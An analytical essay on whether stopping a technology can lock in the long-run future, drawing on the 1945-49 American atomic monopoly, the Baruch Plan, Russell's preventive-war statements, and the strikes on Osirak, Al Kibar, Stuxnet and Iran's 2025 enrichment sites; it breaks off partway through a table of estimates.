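# Can one actor lock in the future by stopping a technology? Irreversibility, path dependence and the value of keeping options open

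## The question and the terms it needs

Forestalling means preventing others from developing or using a technology by force, law, agreement or removing something the technology needs. The forestaller may be a state, a company, a world authority or an AI system. A government that destroyed every plant in the world that could make a particular weapon, for example, might delay the weapon, prevent it permanently, or settle for everyone which long-run futures remain possible. People who argue for or against such acts tend to confuse these three results.

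The mildest is a delay, where the technology arrives later than it otherwise would have. Lasting absence means that it never arrives, or at least not within any period anyone can plan for. Lock-in concerns the whole world, not just the technology. It is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes have a non-trivial probability than before.

Stopping a technology permanently need not lock in the wider future. The United Nations issued a protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers in October 1995, before any army had used one on the battlefield, and it came into force in July 1998. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on attempts to steer technology, reports broad support for the protocol and little interest in the weapons since. Even if they never appear, wars, governments, religions and every other technology could still go in about as many directions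 as before. The same is more obviously true if the weapons are only delayed. But a few years' delay to a technology might be enough for lock-in if the forestaller used the time to make its own position unassailable.

### Path dependence and lock-in

A later outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Most path dependence is short-lived or trivial. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, answers the objection that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. He says that answering it requires finding effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and that change the expected value of the future. An actor who only delays a technology by twenty years may well produce an effect that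 meets the first condition but not the other two.

Lock-in is the strong form of this, and it is hard to define. Forethought rejects defining it as a state of society that nobody can leave, because what matters is what those in power will do, not what they are able to do. Suppose a ruling council forbids a technology and renews the ban every year for ten thousand years. The councillors could lift the ban at any time, but they never do. Under that definition, this society is not locked in, although it is close to the central case that people have in mind when they use the term.

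One could say instead that a state is locked in if it will very probably persist. That fails as well, because a society might be confined to a narrow range of changing conditions, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust, without any one condition persisting. The definition that Forethought prefers comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) On their account, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if two things hold:

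- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities have non-trivial probabilities.

Suppose there are four possible long-run outcomes, each with a probability of 25%. If an event raises one of them to 97% and lowers the other three to 1% each, that is lock-in, even though all four remain possible. If the event instead removes one outcome and leaves the others at a third each, that is path dependence but hardly lock-in.

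Under this definition, lock-in can happen even if nothing stays the same. For example, if one country rather than another came to dominate the world, its system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but its victory could still have ruled out most of what was possible before. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also describe a special case, global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

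The definition still has two weaknesses. Nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large the reduction must be, so there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, as Forethought concedes. Uncertainty can also shrink because somebody finds out what was going to happen anyway, which is learning rather than lock-in. It therefore matters that an event changed the probabilities and could have gone the other way.

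### Capacity and the singleton

A forestaller attacks capacity, meaning the knowledge, trained people, materials, equipment and money needed to develop a technology. Some of these are easier to control than others. Sandberg notes that the general secrets of nuclear weapons proved impossible to keep, but the practical engineering was demanding enough that governments could restrict raw materials, processes and key components. If a forestaller removes the equipment but leaves the knowledge, people and money, most of what is needed to replace the equipment remains.

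An actor that could reach all of these everywhere, and keep doing so, would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. Bostrom also describes how forestalling could lead to a singleton, since an agency with a decisive lead in some technology could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in fields that matter to its security.

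Most forestallers do not have this much power. The music industry, for example, managed to restrict consumer players for digital audio tape because it feared people would use them to make high-fidelity copies at home. But it had no power over the rest of the future, and even its power over copying did not last, because listeners later turned to file sharing.

### Irreversible steps and open options

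A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay. Irreversibility is different from lock-in. Knocking down a house is irreversible but changes almost nothing in the long run, while the council with its annual ban closes off many options using only steps it could reverse.

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists can estimate it in numbers when they know the probabilities, but often they don't. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities or justify them, and may not be able to list the possible outcomes. The advice to keep options open is most attractive in this situation, but it is also hardest to apply, because more than one option is usually at stake.

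*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on advanced AI, describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology if nobody acts. Some developments would make restrictions more costly, more intrusive, or harder to enforce or verify, perhaps to the point where restraint is no longer feasible. For instance, if states cannot track the computing hardware that already exists, they cannot run a regime that depends on locating and monitoring it. So a government may lose the option of stopping a technology if it lets it go ahead, but it may also lose the option of having the technology if it stops it. The principle of keeping options open does not settle which loss is worse, because that depends on which could be repaired later, by whom, and with what sacrifices.

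### Does every possible technology arrive in the end?

According to one general argument, forestalling a technology can only delay it. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls this the technological completion conjecture: as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A neglected capability stays within reach because researchers may come upon it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom does not mean that history had to go as it did. The Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all in that form.

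Sandberg takes the conjecture to mean that technology is not path-dependent in the long run. Funding, bans and accidents affect which capabilities come first and how long the others take, but if the conjecture is right, they do not affect which capabilities people end up with. He grants that it cannot be literally true of every machine, because there are far more possible machines than anyone could build with finite time and resources. He thinks it is defensible to say that an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability it wanted, and that one small group wanting it may be enough. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

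Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A forestaller who wants lasting absence has to bring about the second case, or else make the conjecture's condition fail by stopping technological development as a whole. Stopping all development is a vastly larger undertaking and would come much closer to fixing the wider future.

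It is hard to see what evidence could refute the conjecture, because it sets no deadline and a believer can describe any missing technology as merely late. Even if the conjecture is true, obtaining a capability does not mean using it, and the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the institutions in place at the time, as Bostrom points out. Sandberg gives the example that if people had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics. Both technologies would have arrived in either history. A delay can therefore matter enormously, and could even contribute to lock-in, even if every technology eventually arrives.

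### The record of restraint

A long list of technologies that people overlooked, delayed or abandoned counts against the conjecture. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey by Matthijs Maas, collects several dozen. Some of the delays had nothing to do with danger. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed such a simple improvement. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned them. Other cases were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, never got past the planning stage.

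According to the survey, states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. That majority depends heavily on including programmes that were only considered. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. So 21 of the 31 never acquired deliverable weapons, but 14 of those 21 never launched a programme. Of the 17 that did, seven stopped or failed before acquiring deliverable weapons, and South Africa later gave up the weapons it had built. That makes eight of 17, a little under half.

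In each of these cases, a state did without nuclear weapons while others kept them. Most of the survey's cases are similar, in that somebody refrained, lost interest or ran out of money. They are good evidence that a technology can stay unbuilt for a long time even when it looks useful, but much weaker evidence that one actor can stop others who want a technology from building it.

Maas thinks his list understates how common restraint is, because unbuilt technologies get little attention while failures of arms control are remembered. He has since compiled a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which, he says, need much further analysis. He is right to be cautious, since in some cases, as he accepts, the people in charge gave up because they thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and a project that was never viable is weak evidence about restraint.

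Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects of AI, chose cases in which some actors had strong incentives to go ahead with a technology but held back or moved cautiously. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on their studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (experiments that deliberately infect volunteers). Jeffrey Heninger, who did those studies, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that existing institutions were enough to produce long pauses. If he is right, a technology can stay absent for a long time without a world authority, which further weakens the inference from its absence to somebody controlling the future. He adds that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than its spread, because once a technology exists, other countries can copy the designs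 and see the benefits.

Sandberg compares bans that held with bans that did not. In his examples, a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. Export controls on encryption in the 1990s faced the first of these problems because code spreads easily. Bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, because scientists and companies mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law.

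The successes he cites are less encouraging than they look. Human reproductive cloning has not happened, but he attributes this to very low demand. The 1977 convention against hostile weather modification covered a technology that was unreliable then and still has no militarily useful form. It would be rash to credit either absence to the prohibition alone. He also writes that "none of the bans have been watertight", and he predicts that someone will eventually develop dangerous technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, whatever the law says.

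This record is too short to show whether the conjecture or its critics are right, because it covers only decades and centuries and the conjecture is about all of time. But it does suggest where to look in any particular case.

### Four questions

Whether an act of forestalling brings delay, lasting absence or lock-in depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the forestaller reach every source of the capacity? A destroyed factory means little if a second one stands in another country, or if the people who designed it are still at work.

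2. What would rebuild it? Surviving knowledge, money and a strong motive make for a short delay. So may general scientific progress, which can make a lost technology cheaper to recover than it was to invent.

3. Will the forestaller and its successors keep wanting to prevent it? A ban that must last for centuries has to outlive the people who imposed it, along with their fears, their budgets and possibly their state.

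4. Who can reverse the decision? If many independent actors can, the wider future probably stays open. If only the forestaller can, everything turns on whether it ever will, and a power that nobody expects it to use keeps very little open.

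## The American monopoly of the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

From the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. No other state has come so close to having the chance to stop everyone else from developing a decisive technology. American leaders knew early on that the chance would pass. In April 1945, before the first test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years. But he thought the United States was practically certain to lose that position eventually, because many scientists in many countries already knew parts of the work (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

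The American government could try to keep the secrets and the uranium to itself. It could hand the whole industry to an international body. Or it could use the bomb, or the threat of it, to stop the Soviet Union.

### Secrecy and uranium

Uranium looked like the weak point of the Soviet programme. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore (at least half uranium), while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2%. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, quickly took control of sources outside the United States. From April 1946, export restrictions covered any equipment that might help produce uranium.

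These measures targeted materials and equipment but did not affect the rest of Soviet capacity. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth report, an official account of the wartime project. Soviet spies had penetrated that project, and German specialists were soon working near Moscow and on the Black Sea. Soviet physicists also knew for certain that a bomb could work, which Steury calls an incalculable advantage.

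Even the control of uranium was much weaker than it looked. By 1946 Soviet miners were exploiting poor but usable deposits in the Urals. Western analysts had no direct evidence of them, but they got a strong hint in January 1947, when they learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. All American producers together made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and no other use could explain such a quantity. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The CIA's analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the country did not have enough ore for such a programme.

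The shortage of good ore hampered the Soviet programme, though nobody can say by how much. But the shortage also misled the Americans, who in March 1948 still assumed in their estimates that the export controls were working.

### An international owner

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which divided atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. It proposed that nations could carry on the safe activities while an international Atomic Development Authority took over the dangerous ones, including uranium mining and the running of plants that could make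 material for bombs.

The consultants preferred ownership to inspection because inspectors of nationally owned plants would have to work out what each owner intended and whether any material was missing. If no state were allowed to own such a plant, finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs.

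The scheme depended on Soviet cooperation. It relied on transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, wanted tougher terms. He introduced the Baruch Plan, which Williams (2005) calls revolutionary, at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It kept the international authority but added swift and certain penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control, including the penalties, was working.

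Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning the weapon, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the system of control afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would send foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would require the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The dispute over the veto made agreement harder, because the Soviet government could expect to be in the minority whenever the Council voted on punishment.

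At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little without the Soviet Union, whose territory most needed inspecting. Talks dragged on until the Soviet test. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from June 2026, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency that followed in 1957 had much weaker powers.

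*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these proposals, finds that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, though the support may be tenuous. Stalin decided in 1945 to push for a bomb, and there is little sign that he seriously considered international control, so a gentler plan might also have failed.

American officials also considered a smaller step, which was to stop making bombs while the talks went on. *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes a secret memorandum from October 1946 in which the physicist Richard Tolman analysed this option. The step was physically reversible, since the factories could have restarted, but Tolman worried that if the government made much of stopping and later resumed, it would seriously harm international relations.

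### Bertrand Russell and preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it believes war is inevitable but not imminent, and that waiting would increase the danger. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known person associated with the idea in these years, though people still disagree about whether he advocated it.

In a private letter of 1 September 1945, Russell wrote that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to establish a world empire. He also wrote that he would not dream of advocating this. The Bertrand Russell Research Centre lists the letter in its chronology.

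In public, Russell proposed an ultimatum. In October 1945 he called for a confederation led by the United States. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after time for reflection, he wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would be met, and a pretext would not be hard to find. After the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, he wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept it, if necessary by threatening war. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949 when Russell proposed such pressure.

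Russell's most notorious statement came in a talk at Westminster School in November 1948. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said there were three alternatives if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy: war before it had atomic bombs, war afterwards with far greater destruction, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and clearly preferred the earlier war to the later one. Time magazine later printed a cruder version, in which he said the West must either fight and win before Russia had the bomb or lie down and let the Russians govern. Russell disowned that sentence. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces it to a newspaper report and notes that it is not in the published text of the talk.

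Russell's later accounts contradict one another. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a Communist invention. The next year he acknowledged he had favoured threatening war over the Baruch Plan. In a 1959 BBC interview recalled in The Spectator (1996), John Freeman asked whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, and Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He added that he had not advocated a nuclear war but had thought it might be necessary to fight if the Russians kept refusing, since nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Soon afterwards he said he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats. In the 1960s he claimed to have made them only in private, which was untrue.

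Blitz argues that Russell publicly advocated a conditional threat meant to avoid war, and that critics left out the condition. This is right about most of his public statements. But the condition matters less if the person making the threat expects a refusal, and in May 1948 Russell told a correspondent that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He added that war would be worthwhile even though Western Europe would be lost to civilisation for centuries.

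Some Americans went further than Russell, though their views did not become policy. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unallied country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, a government adviser, reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

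### The bombs and the estimates

Whether force could have worked depended on how many bombs the United States had and how much time was left. The Department of Energy (1993) gives the official figures, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | US weapons, Department of Energy | US weapons, Gartner | American estimate of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Not for "some years" |
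| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Unchanged five days before the test |

The two series differ by more than a factor of two in some years, but both show a tiny arsenal until 1948. By the official count, the American bombs of 1947 had a combined yield of about a quarter of a megaton.

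The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 it gave a range of four years. By July 1948, its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, about four years too late. Its analysts gave that date again on 24 August 1949. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that they repeated it after the bomb had exploded, three days before Truman announced the test on 23 September.

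### Why the United States did not act

The mistaken estimates removed any sense of urgency and made waiting look like good strategy, even to someone who favoured force. If the first Soviet bomb had come in mid-1953, the United States would have had more than 800 weapons by then. Instead, the monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming large. The CIA's analysts also consistently advised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, so the government had less reason to risk attacking first.

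Stopping the Soviet programme by force would also have required a list of targets. American intelligence knew that German scientists were working on uranium at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, but it did not know about the mines in the Urals, and Soviet security had cut off most news of the programme. Bombers might have destroyed a few plants but left enough capacity elsewhere to rebuild them.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive against about seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender. During the offensive, the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe, and the allies whom the United States meant to protect would have suffered much of the harm.

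Secrecy made the choice harder to discuss. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, complained that almost nobody knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

There were also moral and political objections. In April 1950 NSC-68, a policy document that shaped American strategy in the Cold War, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that responsibility for the attack would be morally corrosive, that many people at home and even more abroad would doubt the war was just, and that victory would make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan had already proposed an alternative, the patient containment of Soviet expansion. He warned that threats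 could put the Soviet leaders in a position where giving way would be too damaging.

These reasons are hard to separate, but events after the Soviet test help. By 1950 the Americans knew that the Soviet Union had the bomb and still did not attack, so their earlier false estimates cannot be the whole explanation. The official count gives them 299 weapons, while *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, compiled by the campaign group CNDP, gives the Soviet Union about five. NSC-68 does not prove that moral doubts were decisive, because the Soviet army in Europe remained a strong military reason for restraint and officials may prefer to record respectable motives. But NSC-68 also raises the problem of what to do after winning, which officials had little need to invent.

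### What a permanent monopoly would have required

If the Soviet Union had given in to an ultimatum in 1947, or had lost a war, the Americans would then have had to make sure that it never built a bomb. Soviet engineers were managing with poor ore, so inspecting a few rich mines would not have been enough. Inspectors would have needed the right to search mines, factories and laboratories across the country, at short notice, for as long as anyone remembered how to build the weapon. Nuclear power made this harder. In a 1946 policy paper, published by the Office of the Historian, American officials wrote that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from a bomb. They could not yet see a realistic inspection system that would stop a country from taking that step.

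Stopping the Soviet Union would also not have been enough, because Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons by 1964. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to impose the same controls on two of its own allies, and every later president would have had to be willing to enforce them. Israel's later strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria had a much narrower aim, since each was meant to stop only one country's programme.

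This would have given the United States some of the power of a world government. A state that can enter any factory on Earth and punish any government that resists decides the most important questions of war and security for everyone, even if it doesn't write other countries' tax laws or run their schools. That comes close to what Bostrom means by a singleton, at least if the supremacy lasts. Russell called it "world empire" in 1945.

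The Baruch Plan would have given these powers to an international authority, so many states would have had a say in how they were used. But a great power that broke the rules would not have submitted to the authority without a fight, and in 1946 only the United States could plausibly have fought it. A successful ultimatum might therefore have kept the bomb from other countries only by determining much more about the future than who had atomic weapons.

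### Did the weapon itself become locked in?

The failure to stop the bomb may also have closed off options. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that the bomb became locked in for two reasons.

The first is the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not yet know or agree on how dangerous it is. In 1945 leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built armed forces, alliances and strategies around the weapon, which made it hard to give up. Tolman's memorandum fits this account. In 1946 an official adviser could seriously analyse whether to stop production, but a few years later nobody in an influential position could entertain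 the idea.

The other reason is that people believe nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far worse when they do happen. Leaders and citizens today get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on other countries and later generations. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president would face a risk of about 4% over a four-year term, which might seem tolerable. Over a century, the risk would be about 63%, and over five centuries more than 99%. Each generation could reach the same conclusion as the last and keep the weapons, until war broke out.

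The size of the American arsenal, at least, was not locked in. According to *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), an official fact sheet, the stockpile fell 84%, from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 5,113 in 2009. By September 2023 it was down to 3,748, as The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* reports.

These cuts weaken the lock-in argument less than they seem to. The remaining stockpile is still about 22 times the size of the 1949 stockpile, and the United States continues to rely on nuclear deterrence. The cuts showed that governments could do without most of their warheads, but not that they could give up the last few thousand. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* objects that people abandon useless technologies without having to forget how to make them. That is true, and South Africa did dismantle its bombs.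 But the states that keep theirs consider them useful, and the lock-in argument is meant to explain that belief.

Total disarmament may also seem less likely than it is because few people have thought about it. Vaughan (2024), in *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony*, complains that scholars have not seriously considered what a disarmed world would look like. Nuclear weapons have persisted for eighty years, but this does not show that every route to abolition now has a trivial probability, which the strict definition of lock-in requires.

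It is also unclear how easily the 1940s could have gone differently. If Stalin would have rejected every workable system of control, a better American proposal would not have stopped the bomb from spreading. Only force might have stopped it, and the United States would then have had to decide what to do with a defeated Soviet Union and with every other country that might one day want a bomb.

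## Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

The United States never attacked the Soviet programme, so nobody can measure how long an attack would have delayed it. Later attacks on other countries' programmes give better evidence. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. A computer worm damaged Iranian equipment around 2010, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear plants since June 2025. As far as outsiders know, none of the three countries has built a bomb.

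That record doesn't show how long the attacks delayed each programme. Nobody knows when, if ever, each country will get a bomb, and the date it would have had one without the attacks is always an estimate.

There are two main routes to the material for a nuclear bomb, and a country that loses one can try the other. One is plutonium, which forms in the fuel of a nuclear reactor. The other is uranium, but natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, usually in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons use about 90%.

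### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to the news site FlaglerLive. Iranian jets had struck the same research centre the previous September, but the CIA judged that they had hit only secondary buildings.

The argument that the raid gained decisive time depends on what happened ten years later. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, and international inspectors then dismantled its nuclear programme. If Osirak had been running throughout the 1980s, Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb before the war began. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter calls this argument the conventional wisdom but doubts it, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

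Iraq would also have found it hard to misuse the reactor unnoticed. According to Iranians.global, French technicians worked there, international inspectors visited regularly, and the French government had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected work on weapons. *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), an opinion article reposted on Hot Air, draws on Reiter's work to estimate that even an undetected effort might not have produced enough plutonium for one bomb until well into the 1990s. Iraq had not started to design the weapon itself.

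Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to compare the programme before and after the June 1981 raid. Iraqi officials had been interested in a weapons option since the mid-1970s, but before the raid they had no organisation, staff or budget for building a bomb. The raid prompted them to start a secret weapons programme. They had to take a slower and more difficult technical route and ran the programme very inefficiently, but within a decade Iraq was on the verge of being able to make nuclear weapons.

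The Israeli raid destroyed the Osirak reactor, but Iraq still had its scientists, its oil money and foreign companies willing to sell it equipment, and its leaders now had a stronger motive to build a bomb. If Reiter's and Braut-Hegghammer's accounts are both right, the raid may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer, since the secret programme had almost succeeded by 1991 and Osirak might not have produced enough plutonium until several years later.

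But this assumes that Saddam would not have ordered a weapons programme if Israel had not attacked. He was already at war with Iran and might have ordered one anyway. In that case, the raid removed one of two routes to a bomb and probably delayed him. Iraqi records can show what officials did after the raid, but not what they would have done without it. Either way, the programme ended because of Iraq's defeat and years of intrusive inspections, not because of the raid.

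### Al Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said the following year that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. The Syrian government denied this, cleared the ruins and put up a different building on the site. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

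Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Its government never admitted having had one, so it did not explain why, but several reasons are plausible. Syria had depended on North Korea for the technology and had far fewer nuclear specialists than Iraq. Foreign intelligence agencies were now watching for a second attempt. Israel also stayed officially silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating and to act as if he had lost nothing.

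The civil war that began in 2011 then deprived Syria of the money to rebuild and, for some years, of control over the area around the site. The war cannot fully explain why Syria did not rebuild, because the country had already gone more than three years without any known attempt to do so.

The attack on Al Kibar was the most successful of these, since the reactor has been gone for 19 years. The bombs destroyed only one building, as they had at Osirak, but Syria had relied on other countries for much of the knowledge it needed to replace it. The raid is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a country that had trained thousands of its own engineers.

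### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that Iran lost about 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges. The security company Kaspersky Lab thought the worm might have set the programme back by five years or more.

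Evidence from the plant suggests a much shorter delay. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* used the IAEA's figures to estimate how many centrifuges were lost. Iran replaced the broken machines quickly, and its output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. The Institute also concluded, in a passage quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay Iran's build-up of low-enriched uranium. Iranian operators had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, which probably limited the damage.

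The rate at which Iran produced enriched uranium is better evidence of Stuxnet's effect than the size of its stock. The political scientist Jon Lindsay found at most a temporary slow-down in production. Some critics of the attack point to the stock of low-enriched uranium, which grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. But a stock keeps growing as long as the plant produces anything and nobody uses it up, so it would have grown even if Stuxnet had halved production.

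Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence that Stuxnet did serious damage is circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the worm may have helped Iran on balance. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), one of her reasons is that the worm revealed weaknesses in the plant's security that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The article also notes that intelligence agencies claim the worm did slow production. Barzashka is right that Iran had more centrifuges afterwards and enriched uranium to higher levels, but Iran may have planned to expand anyway, so this does not show that Stuxnet helped it.

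A setback of months to Iran's programme fits this evidence better than one of five years. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, but Iran still had its uranium, its engineers, the workshops to make new centrifuges and its reasons for wanting them.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In twelve days they disabled, or nearly disabled, all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz and badly damaged or destroyed the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists.

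The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but it was seriously concerned that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. No other country has enriched uranium that far without making nuclear weapons. With further enrichment, that stock would be enough for ten bombs.

Officials disagreed immediately about how much time the strikes had gained. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early review that they had delayed it by months (Military Times, *US strikes set back Iran's nuclear program up to 2 years*, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* gives other estimates. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear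 programme, sources say* reports a more precise account that American intelligence sources gave in May 2026.

| Who made the estimate | Time | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, early review, June 2025 | Months | Delay to the programme | Military Times |
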